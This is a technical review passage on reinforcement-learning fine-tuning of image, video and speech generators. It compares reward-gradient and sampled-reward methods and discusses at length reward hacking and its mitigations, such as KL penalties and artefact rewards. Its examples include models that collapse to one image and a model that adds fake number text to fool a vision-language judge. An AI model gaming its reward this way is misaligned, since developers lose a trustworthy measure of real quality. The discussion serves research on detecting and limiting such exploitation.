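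The least biased estimate was often not the most accurate. With few samples, stopping partway and scoring the network's guess at the finished output could give a more accurate estimate than running every step, especially for sampled estimates, because the guess averages over the randomness of the remaining steps. With the same lookahead, the reward-gradient estimate usually improved faster than the sampled one as samples were added. However, that comparison used the exact product of Jacobians, which practical methods avoid.

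Adding noise at only some of the sampling steps also reduced the error. Part of this reduction comes from making the problem easier, because the outcome is more predictable when fewer steps are random.

The toy test has only two dimensions, which is about the easiest setting for the sampled estimate because the estimate's variance can grow with the number of dimensions. The test is good evidence of where bias enters but weaker evidence of how many samples an image model needs.

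### Spending samples where they count

The redesigns that follow from this analysis are fairly simple. In a case study with an aesthetic reward, Lee and colleagues changed TempFlow-GRPO in three ways:

- They made clipping equally strict at every noise level.
- They moved branches towards low-noise steps, where the estimate is noisiest.
- They dropped the last step from training, because its estimates were still too noisy and clipping removed much of the update, and gave its branches to other steps.

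The aesthetic score then rose faster for the same GPU time, with a similar trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model.

For GenEval, the redesigned method moved the branches the other way, because object counts and positions depend mostly on the high-noise steps and accuracy at the end of sampling matters less. It scored 0.97 at an estimated fifth of TempFlow-GRPO's training cost.

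That equals TempFlow-GRPO's final score. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* lists 0.97 for TempFlow-GRPO after 3,800 training steps and 0.95 for Flow-GRPO after 5,600. The fivefold saving is less certain than the score because Lee and colleagues lacked the resources to rerun TempFlow-GRPO on GenEval and reconstructed its progress from a graph in the original paper. They also could not compare how far the two models had moved from the reference model, and differences in implementation may account for part of the saving.

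A similar experiment modified PCPO, a sampled-reward method for diffusion models that takes a single sample at each of 50 steps. Using several branches at a few steps and none at the others raised HPSv2.1 scores faster and gave a better trade-off with the KL penalty.

For the reward-gradient route, Lee and colleagues replaced the reward gradient at the blurry intermediate prediction with the gradient at the finished image, and gave the high-noise steps more weight. Rewards rose substantially faster on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium. The new estimate is also biased, because it applies the finished image's gradient directly at an earlier step and leaves out the chain of Jacobians between them, much as Direct-Align does. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the exact gradient would be unbiased and call their estimate a practical surrogate.

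### Why aesthetic tests flatter the gradient

Colour, texture and sharpness settle late in sampling, where reward gradients are accurate. Tests that judge only an image's appearance therefore favour reward-gradient methods and barely penalise errors in layout. Lee and colleagues find that earlier work on these methods mostly used such tests, training either on purely aesthetic rewards or on HPSv2.1 with prompts for photographs and paintings that required little specific content.

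When Lee and colleagues trained the same methods on HPSv2.1 with GenEval's prompts, which specify objects and their arrangement, performance dropped sharply. The reward model was the same kind as before, so whether the reward-gradient route is a good choice depends on the prompts as well as on having a differentiable reward.

The DRaFT comparison has the same weakness. DRaFT-1 sends no gradient to the steps before the last, which hardly matters when each prompt names one animal and the reward is purely aesthetic. The factor of 200 is believable for that task, but it would be a poor guess for a prompt that specifies number and position, such as four wolves to the left of a red bench.

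Some tests also favour sampled-reward training. Two of its best-known results are on GenEval and text rendering, and reward-gradient training cannot use the rewards for either without a differentiable surrogate.

### Memory, queries and time

The table lists computational requirements for image models unless otherwise noted. A forward pass here means one run of the network at one noise level, and guidance doubles the number of passes for either route.

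| Cost | Reward-gradient training | Sampled-reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the generator | Activations of each differentiated step, or of one step with checkpointing; 56 GB at K = 1 and 75 GB at K = 4 for one video model | Activations of one step at a time, plus the stored latents |
| Memory for the reward | Activations of the decoder and reward model | None for a backward pass; the reward can run on another machine |
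| Network passes per picture, 50 steps | 50 forward and 1 backward (DRaFT-1); 100 forward and 50 backward (full DRaFT) | 100 forward and 50 backward (DDPO) |
| Pictures scored | 4 per update in DRaFT's small runs | 256 per round in DDPO; 24 per prompt in Flow-GRPO |
| Queries to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4 | Under 250, if the factor of 200 holds there | 50,000 |
| Reported training time | About 6 TPU chip-hours for 2,000 updates on animal prompts | 90 GPU hours to a GenEval score of 0.95 (PEPG); about 410 for Flow-GRPO |

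The training times do not show how much faster one route is than the other, because the tasks, base models and chips all differ. The 90 GPU-hours come from Choi and colleagues, who used eight H100 GPUs, so the run took about 11 hours. The Flow-GRPO figure is calculated from their claim of a 4.6-fold saving.

Even within the sampled route, speed claims depend on who runs the comparison. The flow-matching survey reports that AWM, which trains on finished images without their sampling paths, matches Flow-GRPO on three benchmarks and runs 8 to 24 times faster. But when Choi and colleagues tested both, AWM scored 0.89 on GenEval and 0.80 on text rendering, while Flow-GRPO scored 0.95 and 0.92.

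Storing the whole sampling path seems to take little memory for images, although Choi and colleagues call it memory-intensive. Fifty latents from Stable Diffusion 1.4 take up about 3 megabytes at four bytes per number, while each extra differentiated step of the video model in the table adds about 6 gigabytes. The compute needed to run the network again at every stored step is a larger burden than the memory.

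A slow reward affects the comparison more than anything in the table. If each score took ten seconds, 50,000 sequential queries would take 139 hours, and 250 would take 42 minutes. The slowest rewards tend to be simulators, laboratory measurements and people, none of which normally supplies a gradient. To use the gradient route, which needs fewer queries, a developer would first have to train a differentiable surrogate for the reward and pay for its training data.

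### What developers chose for images and video

Technical reports from companies that build generators show which route worked on large models, though most of their comparisons are in-house. ByteDance used reward gradients in its early 2025 systems. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) describes training an image generator to directly maximise the scores from several reward models, in the style of ReFL. The developers also looked at DPO and DDPO, and judged their own method efficient and effective for optimising several rewards at once. To keep training stable, they had to choose the learning rate and denoising step carefully and use a running average of the weights. They also trained the text encoder along with the image network, which they found improved the match to the prompt and the look of the pictures. *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) keeps a similar sequence of post-training stages.

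ByteDance took the same route for video. In *Seedance 1.0* (2025), training runs the sampler until the reward model can adequately judge the result, then predicts the clean video directly and maximises its reward. This avoids training on the high-noise steps, where this prediction is worst. The paper reports that the method beat DPO, PPO and GRPO in efficiency and results, with better motion, looks and match to the prompt. ByteDance also maximised a weighted sum of rewards on a second network that raises the video's resolution. That network had already been accelerated to run in few steps, which shortens the chain gradients pass through.

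This choice is unusual for video. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, names PPO, DPO and GRPO as the representative methods. It also explains that learning from sampled rewards is hard for video because a whole clip often gets one score, while training has to adjust many steps. Good reward models for video are also difficult to train, which makes DPO attractive.

Several image developers do most of their preference training with DPO, then finish with rewards scored on newly sampled images. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, explains this division by the computation each method needs. DPO learns from comparisons collected in advance and scales easily, whereas GRPO has to generate new images and score each one, so the developers used it only for small, fine-grained refinements. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the same division for the same reason.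 LongCat-Image's developers also built MPO, a replacement for GRPO that drops the comparison within a group so that training need not wait for the whole group to finish.

*Z-Image* (2025) also follows DPO with GRPO, and combines scores for realism, aesthetics and instruction-following into one advantage. It reports that this was much more effective than training on a single reward. *Seedream 2.0* counts handling several rewards as a point in favour of gradients, but evidently both routes can do it.

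Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 uses both routes in turn, according to *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). Training first applies MixGRPO, a sampled-reward method that adds noise in only part of the sampling run. It uses in-house reward models to improve composition and lighting, reduce distortions and match the prompt more closely. SRPO, which uses reward gradients, then improves realism and clarity, alongside an in-house method that shifts the outputs towards a distribution of high-reward pictures.

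This order seems to follow Reward Score Matching closely, with sampled rewards for content and gradients for surface detail, except that SRPO deliberately gives less weight to the late steps. SRPO's main attraction may be its prompt-based reward for realism, which accounted for most of its gain in the human ratings.

These choices may not carry over to newer versions. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) cites DanceGRPO and *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) cites DiffusionNFT, but a team can cite a method without using it.

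### Speech moves to a hybrid

Alibaba began with reward gradients in its speech generators and added sampled rewards later. *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adopted DiffRO, the reward-gradient method for speech tokens, partly because it skips the computationally intensive stages that turn tokens into sound.

The other reason was a weak signal. After these later stages, different token sequences for the same text tend to sound very alike, so it is hard to sort the recordings into good and bad examples for a reward model. Here the renderer causes the problem of nearly equal rewards within a group. Scoring the tokens directly avoids both difficulties. Du and colleagues also apply the KL penalty to the full list of token probabilities at each position instead of to the probability of the whole sequence.

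The successor, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, uses both kinds of reward signal. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation*, describe five training stages, of which two use rewards:

- In the third stage, the renderer stays fixed and the language model learns from GRPO together with a filtered form of DiffRO. GRPO rewards whole sequences for content, duration, diversity and prosody, while DiffRO supplies corrections token by token. Training computes both before any audio exists, which keeps samples cheap.
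- In the fifth stage, the language model stays fixed and the flow-matching renderer learns from sampled rewards on its final output, for speaker similarity, intelligibility and perceived quality.

The split follows from what each part controls. The renderer largely determines how the speaker's voice sounds, so a reward for voice similarity belongs there. Chen and colleagues recommend that when a fault is already visible in the tokens, the language model be trained on the tokens without running the renderer, which saves compute. They present their history of these systems as an interpretation, not a controlled comparison, so it is better evidence of the choice than of how much it helped.

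Other speech developers rely on sampled rewards. *SwanVoice* (2026) describes a DiffusionNFT-style update for long monologues and dialogues, with an added penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. The update optimises only speaker similarity and phoneme error rate, and it can use the error rate without a differentiable surrogate.

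## How models come to exploit the reward

Researchers have found reward hacking, in which the score rises but the outputs do not improve, with both learned rewards and hand-written rules. They have found it with and without access to the reward's gradient, but it is less clear whether that access makes it worse.

### What hacked outputs look like

The most extreme form is collapse to a single image. When Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on aesthetic scores for animal prompts, the pictures first improved, then grew less varied until the model produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time. They tried to prevent this with dropout, which switches off a random part of the aesthetic predictor each time it scores a picture, but the model collapsed even at a dropout rate of 0.95. Dropout probably failed because it changes the score at random from one update to the next, while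 the same image still scores best on average.

Without a KL penalty, even a reward that ranked all images correctly would push the model toward collapse, because the average reward is highest when every output is the best-scoring image. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* that scoring images one at a time cannot measure diversity, which is a property of the whole set.

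A milder form of exploitation is a drift in style. Black and colleagues trained on the same aesthetic predictor with sampled rewards, and their model shifted from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. This may be because most of the images that people rated highest in the predictor's training data are artworks. Clark and colleagues found that training on HPSv2 made pictures more colourful and less photorealistic. When they trained on a mixture of HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic score, the model sometimes drew elaborate pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

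A change of style is not always reward hacking. Black and colleagues also rewarded pictures for matching prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", using the vision-language model LLaVA to describe each picture. Nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons. The researchers offer two explanations. The pretraining data may show animals doing human things mostly in cartoons, so the model was drawing such scenes in their usual style. Or LLaVA may recognise the content of cartoons more easily, in which case the model was exploiting the reward.

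Rewards that check content can lead to emptier pictures. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of discrete tokens. The model produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, both when the reward was an object detector and when it was a vision-language model that judged whether the picture matched the prompt. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes white backgrounds in pictures from a model trained with DiffusionNFT. A plain background makes an object easier to detect, and neither kind of check rewards an interesting setting.

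Hong and colleagues also found duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. These faults appeared with every reward they tried, including HPSv2 combined with the object detector. The detector can recognise a person with three arms, and HPSv2 can still score the picture highly for its colours.

The model can also mislead the scoring network more directly. Black and colleagues tried to train a model to draw a requested number of animals, again with LLaVA as the judge. The model learned to add garbled text resembling the number to its pictures, and LLaVA judged these pictures correct even when the number of animals was wrong. Networks trained to match images with text often give too much weight to writing inside a picture.

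Speech models can exploit a reward computed from an intermediate output. In the DiffRO experiment on sound quality, for example, the speech tokens came to match the requested rating, but the finished audio hardly changed.

### How the true reward turns down

Much of the thinking about reward hacking comes from research on language models. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which measured how the true reward changes as training on a learned reward continues. Collecting human judgements at every stage would have taken too much time and money, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold reward.

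The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, reinforcement learning followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results, and $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for instance, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 and is back to zero when $d$ is 7.4. Larger proxy models gave a higher peak and a slower fall. Picking the best of several samples, which leaves the weights alone, followed a similar curve with $\beta d$ in place of $\beta\log d$.

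Random errors in the reward cannot by themselves explain the fall. Suppose the measured reward is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with variance 1 among the reference model's outputs. Reweighting those outputs by $e^{r/\beta}$, with $\beta$ again the weight of the KL penalty, raises the average of each part by $1/\beta$. The KL divergence is $1/\beta^2$, so $d = 1/\beta$. The measured reward therefore rises by $2d$ and the true reward by $d$. Half of the measured gain comes from the error, but the true reward keeps rising. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as large errors on outputs that the reference model rarely produces and that the trained model can reach only by giving up true reward.

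In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and others found that quality similarly rose and then fell with DPO and related methods, so over-optimization can occur even without a separate reward model.

Image models have similar curves, though usually with other reward models in place of the true reward. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on the CLIP score alone. They also tracked ICT, which like CLIP measures the match to the prompt, and HPS and HP, which predict human preference. The table gives the change from the starting model.

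| Training steps | CLIP (the reward) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

The first 200 steps produced almost half the final gain in CLIP and barely changed the preference scores. The last 100 steps added only 0.7 points to CLIP, while HP fell by another 3.4. ICT rose throughout, so the pictures probably matched their prompts better. The preference scores fell because the CLIP score does not measure preference.

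Ba and colleagues suggest that weak reward models are easier to exploit. In their test on pairs of images, CLIP predicted human choices with 60% accuracy, HPS with 73%, and ICT and HP with about 88%. ICT and one of the two test datasets come from earlier work by Ba and others, so the accuracy gap may be smaller on other data. High average accuracy also offers only limited protection, because training moves the model towards images the reward still gets wrong.

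Their other explanation is that prompts differ in the highest reward they allow, while training aims at one global bound $C$ for all of them. Because $C$ is a constant in the loss they give, $C - r(x)$, changing it would not change the gradient. But the difference between prompts could still matter. If an image of "a plain grey wall" can't score as high as one of "a sunset over mountains" without exploiting the reward, training that keeps raising the reward for both will run out of real improvements to the wall first.

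Some sampled-reward runs also continue after quality stops improving. In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) used PPO to train a fast image sampler, rewarding it for producing images similar to a slower model's. The reward kept rising after image quality had levelled off, so they used a separate measure of quality to decide how long to train. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the evaluation scores of the model trained on HPSv2 began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps.

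### The case against reward gradients

According to Hong and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues hypothesized that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they use the reward's gradient directly. This is plausible because changing an image along an image classifier's gradient can completely alter the classifier's answer, even when the change is too small for people to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

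This is possible because a picture has so many pixels. Suppose the reward's slope has the same size $g$ for each of the picture's 786,432 colour values, but is positive for some and negative for others. Changing every value by 0.001 in the direction of its slope raises the reward by about $786g$. If the direction of each change is random instead, the reward typically changes by only $0.9g$. Random changes would almost never match the direction given by the gradient.

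Reward-gradient training changes the generator's weights, which affect every picture the model makes, so it cannot change pixels independently. Clark and colleagues tested a case close to an adversarial attack by training a diffusion model to draw mice that an image classifier would label as cats. The model kept the shape of the mouse and gave it cat-like textures. This exploited the classifier's heavy reliance on texture, but the change was visible and could spread across many pictures.

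Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, provide the most direct evidence that steep reward gradients go with hacking. They define the sharpness of a reward as its largest drop within a small distance $\rho$ of an image, averaged over images, and approximate it with one step against the gradient:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x) - r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)\right]$$

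For a very small step, the sharpness is $\rho$ times the length of the gradient. Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K and tracked the sharpness during training. It correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. As the images moved to steeper parts of the HPSv2 reward, their scores from the other two reward models tended to fall.

This fits the adversarial explanation but does not establish it, because sharpness and overtraining could both increase during a run without one causing the other. Kim and Sim also used PickScore and ImageReward because they could not measure human preference for every image. PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so they may share some errors.

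The paper also describes an intervention, which is better evidence than the correlation. Kim and Sim replaced the reward of each image with an estimate of the worst reward nearby:

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta)$$

They computed $\delta$ with one step against the reward's gradient, then updated the generator with the gradient of the reward at $x + \delta$. If a tiny change to an image would remove its high score, the image gets little credit for that score. They applied the same idea to the generator's weights, so that the reward also had to stay high when the weights changed slightly. They report that each method reduced reward hacking and that the two worked better together. In an example with DRaFT-LV, ordinary training raised the HPSv2.1 score while other scores fell and the images got worse. Training on the flattened reward improved all the scores shown.

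This suggests that sharp parts of the reward contribute to hacking when training uses gradients. But all the runs used gradients, so it is unclear whether training on sampled rewards would have exploited the same parts less.

### Hacking without reward gradients

The experiments on Janus-Pro show that hacking does not depend on reward gradients. Hong and colleagues used only the values of sampled rewards, and the score they trained on usually rose while others fell. Training with the object detector or the prompt-matching model lowered human-preference and aesthetic scores. Training with HPSv2 raised the aesthetic score but worsened the match between objects and prompts. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures were still oversaturated.

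To find the source of the broken anatomy, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible structural faults. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in only 108 pairs, or 53%, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample of this size. The aesthetic predictor did so in 42% of pairs. ImageReward reached 68%, counting each tie as half a point. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Since most of these rewards hardly penalise a third arm, training on either their gradients or their values does little to stop the model from drawing one.

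Training may not have caused all the faults. Hong and colleagues report that training on existing rewards did not noticeably improve their own measure of artefacts, but this doesn't show that artefacts became more common. Janus-Pro-1B, the version used for the main measurements, is small and may have drawn extra limbs before any reward training. The falls in other scores are therefore better evidence of hacking than the faulty images.

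To fill the gap, Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that they did not retrain. Instead, an automatic procedure improved the wording of its instructions using about 200 example images. The model answers whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and the reward is the probability of "no" relative to "yes":

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

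If the probabilities are 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", the reward is 0.25. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, an accuracy of 80%. The table shows the results on WISE, an automatic benchmark, when Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to training.

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
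| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Object detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| Object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 |
| HPSv2 and object detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| HPSv2, object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 |

Adding ArtifactReward increased realism in every case. With HPSv2, it also lowered the aesthetic score, perhaps because the pictures became less saturated. Even the models trained without ArtifactReward scored higher than the original model on all three of the benchmark's measures, which complicates the paper's account of hacking. Reward training seems to have introduced some faults while improving the pictures in other respects. Models could also learn to exploit ArtifactReward, because it gave the higher score to the faulty image in 39 pairs.

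### A reward with ripples

A small example separates the effect of the gradient estimator from everything else that differs between the two routes. Let the output be a single number, $x = \theta + 0.01\,\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, and let the reward be

$$r(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The first term represents real quality. The second is the ripple from the earlier surrogate example, here standing for small errors in the reward model, and it makes the slope swing between −9 and 11:

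$$r'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x)$$

The pathwise gradient uses this slope. Each ripple is only 0.0063 wide, so the samples spread over several ripples and the cosine averages almost exactly zero. The slope therefore averages 1, with a variance of $100 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 50$.

With $\theta$ as the baseline, the score-function estimate is

$$\frac{(r(x)-\theta)\,\epsilon}{0.01} = \epsilon^2 + \epsilon\sin(1000x)$$

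Its average is also 1, and its variance is about 2.5, with 2 from the first term and about 0.5 from the second. The pathwise gradient therefore needs 20 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy. Without the ripple, the pathwise gradient would be the better of the two, as in the earlier example with a linear reward.

Individual pathwise gradients are often badly wrong here, and many have the wrong sign. But the errors cancel on average, so both estimators move $\theta$ in the direction of real quality at the same average rate. Tighkhorshid and colleagues make the same point about training a diffusion model with either method on the same chain of random steps. The equivalence holds as long as the reward has no jumps and neither method truncates its gradient. Access to the reward's gradient does not by itself change the objective, so any systematic difference in reward hacking has to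 come from something else, such as noise in the estimates, truncation, the sampler, or the speed of training.

The amount of sampling noise matters because it determines which errors average out. If its standard deviation is $\sigma$, the average slope is

$$1 + 10\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}\cos(1000\theta)$$

At $\sigma = 0.01$ the ripple disappears. At $\sigma = 0.001$ the average slope ranges from −5.1 to 7.1, so training with either estimator would get stuck near the top of a ripple. Training with the score-function gradient would then exploit the same error as training with the pathwise gradient, even though it doesn't use a derivative of the reward.

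The sampler can affect how much a generator gains from exploiting the reward. A generator can learn a separate adjustment for each starting noise rather than shifting all its outputs by the same amount. In the example, moving each output by at most 0.0032 would put it on the crest of a ripple, which would raise its reward by up to 0.02 without a proportionate improvement in the output. With a deterministic sampler, as in Clark and colleagues' main experiments, the generator keeps this gain. If the sampler adds noise of 0.01 after each adjustment, the gain averages out.

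Sampled-reward methods that score denoising steps need added noise during training, so they may be less able to exploit very fine errors in the reward. This protection is weaker if the noise becomes small near the end of sampling, as it does in Flow-GRPO. It does not prevent models from exploiting broad errors, such as a preference for bright colours, because these remain despite the noise. DiffusionNFT can use a deterministic sampler and lacks this protection.

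Truncated backpropagation is another possible cause. DRaFT-1 gets no gradient for the steps that settle the layout, so it may favour texture instead. Zhang and colleagues show over-detailed images with high-frequency noise from DRaFT and ReFL, which would fit this explanation. But sampled-reward training can produce similar noise if the reward favours it. Black and colleagues got high-frequency noise and sharp edges when they rewarded large JPEG files.

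Noisy gradient estimates can move the model at random. After 100 single-sample updates in the ripple example, the intended movement is 100 step sizes. The random movement has a standard deviation of about 71 step sizes for the pathwise gradient and 16 for the score-function gradient. In a real model with millions of weights, some of this random movement would take the model away from the reference model without increasing the reward.

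A method that optimises the reward faster can be mistaken for one that is more prone to hacking it. DRaFT was so much faster than DDPO in the aesthetic test that, after the same number of scored images, it could be well into overoptimisation while DDPO had barely started.

### Comparing runs at equal reward or equal KL

To compare the two methods fairly, researchers can train both models to the same measured reward and then ask people which pictures are better. If the reward-gradient model does worse, more of its score came from changes that people do not value. Researchers can also compare the models at the same KL divergence from the reference model to see which has improved more. If both methods solved the KL-penalised objective exactly with the same reward and penalty, they would produce the same distribution of pictures and therefore the same amount of hacking.

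KL divergence is an imperfect scale for comparing methods. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain in reward. Some of that movement had little to do with the reward, so it is useful to compare runs at equal reward as well.

Zhang and colleagues came close to comparing the two routes at equal reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with 1.5 million prompts, using their own version of each method. Reward-weighted training and RAFT both learn from sampled pictures without using the reward's gradient, but RAFT repeatedly retrains on the current model's best images. They ran each method until its reward levelled off, except for RAFT, which diverged. Five people then judged each comparison between pictures, across 400 prompts. The scores in the table are for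 the dataset that supplied the training prompts.

| Method | Uses reward gradient | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| Policy gradient | No | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted | No | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | No | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

DRaFT and the policy-gradient method had almost the same ImageReward score, yet people ranked the policy-gradient method first and DRaFT third. DRaFT's aesthetic score was also lower than the untrained model's. ReFL had the highest reward but ranked low. These results support the hypothesis.

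But the policy-gradient runs also kept the original denoising loss, which Zhang and colleagues added to prevent overoptimisation. The policy-gradient method's advantage could come entirely from that loss. The DRaFT run also looks unusually weak. It finished far below ReFL on ImageReward, whereas Clark and colleagues found that the one-step version of DRaFT slightly outperformed ReFL on HPSv2. RAFT came last even though it doesn't use the reward's gradient, so avoiding that gradient did not guarantee better pictures.

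A better test would give both routes the same protection against hacking. A method can use reward gradients and still penalise movement away from the reference model, as *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) does to try to reduce overoptimisation. Evaluations can also match methods on diversity as well as reward. *iADD* (2026) compares the diversity of several methods at a fixed reward and their reward at a fixed diversity, so a method cannot do well on one merely by sacrificing the other.

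In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several methods until each reached an aesthetic score of about 6.0, then compared them on 12 other measures. None of the methods in the table uses reward gradients. SGPO, the paper's own method, gives different rewards to the early, middle and late sampling steps. FID measures the distance between two sets of images, so lower is better.

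| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 5.514 | 0.916 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 0.897 | 95.2 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 0.793 | 63.3 | 0.643 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 0.676 | 101.4 | 0.517 |
| B2DiffusionRL | 6.029 | 0.965 | 53.3 | 0.647 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 0.998 | 49.4 | 0.653 |

Among methods that learn only from reward values, FID varied by a factor of two at nearly the same measured reward, and ImageReward ranged from well below the untrained model's score to above it. A similar gap between one reward-gradient method and one sampled-reward method would therefore be weak evidence that the gradient caused it, unless both runs used the same sampler, penalty and training steps.

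## Ways of limiting reward hacking

Developers can limit reward hacking by restricting how much training changes the model, by changing the reward, or by testing the model's outputs and stopping training in time. Most of these measures could work with both differentiable and non-differentiable rewards, though researchers have usually tested each measure with only one kind.

### The KL penalty in practice

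In sampled-reward training, an algorithm can compute the KL penalty step by step from the two models' predicted means, as DPOK does. For Flow-GRPO's noisy sampler, with step size $\Delta$ and noise $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\Delta}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a}+\frac{a}{2}\right)^2 \frac{1-t}{t}\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

The penalty for the same change in velocity is 81 times as large at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$, so it constrains the late steps much more than the early ones.

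Reward-gradient training can add a similar term to its loss and differentiate the sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = -r(x_0) + \beta\sum_t w_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\|^2$$

where $w_t$ weights the steps. With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, each step has only one possible outcome, so the KL divergence between two models that disagree is infinite. The squared difference between their predictions takes its place. If the algorithm treats the latents in this term as constants, its gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain. DRaFT-1 could then penalise changes at all 50 steps even though the reward's gradient reaches only the last one. The penalty needs an extra network evaluation at each step it covers. With LoRA it doesn't need a second copy of the model, because switching the LoRA weights off restores the reference model.

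### Less hacking or slower hacking

Liu and colleagues report that the KL penalty limited reward hacking in Flow-GRPO. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *GARDO* with the same base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table shows their results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. HPSv3 is a newer model of human preference, and diversity is the average distance between pictures generated from the same prompt. GARDO is the paper's own method.

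| Training | GenEval | PickScore | ClipScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, no penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.94 | 22.06 | 28.5 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.5 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its diversity weighting | 0.95 | 22.1 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
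| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The penalty kept diversity almost unchanged and raised HPSv3 slightly, but GenEval reached only 0.81. The penalised model had made less progress in optimising the reward after the same number of steps. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) argue in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that the penalty mainly slows optimisation in this way. They compared the images qualitatively and found that runs with and without the penalty showed similar faults, such as missing backgrounds and recurring styles, once they reached similar rewards.

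Working with reward gradients, Clark and colleagues tried a KL penalty and early stopping, but found that scaling down the LoRA weights after training transferred better to a second reward than either method did.

An idealised learner helps to explain why the findings differ. Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of every picture by $e^{\eta r}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. After $k$ rounds the model is

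$$p_k(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{k\eta\, r(x)}$$

This is exactly the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1/(k\eta)$. For this learner, strengthening the penalty gives the same model as stopping earlier, so the penalty would only slow hacking, as Liang and colleagues say.

Real training strays from this path because its gradients are noisy and the model uses the same weights for all pictures. For a given average reward, the model on the path is the one closest to the reference model, so a penalty that pulls training back towards the path should reduce the damage even when the reward is the same. How much it helps depends on how far training would otherwise stray.

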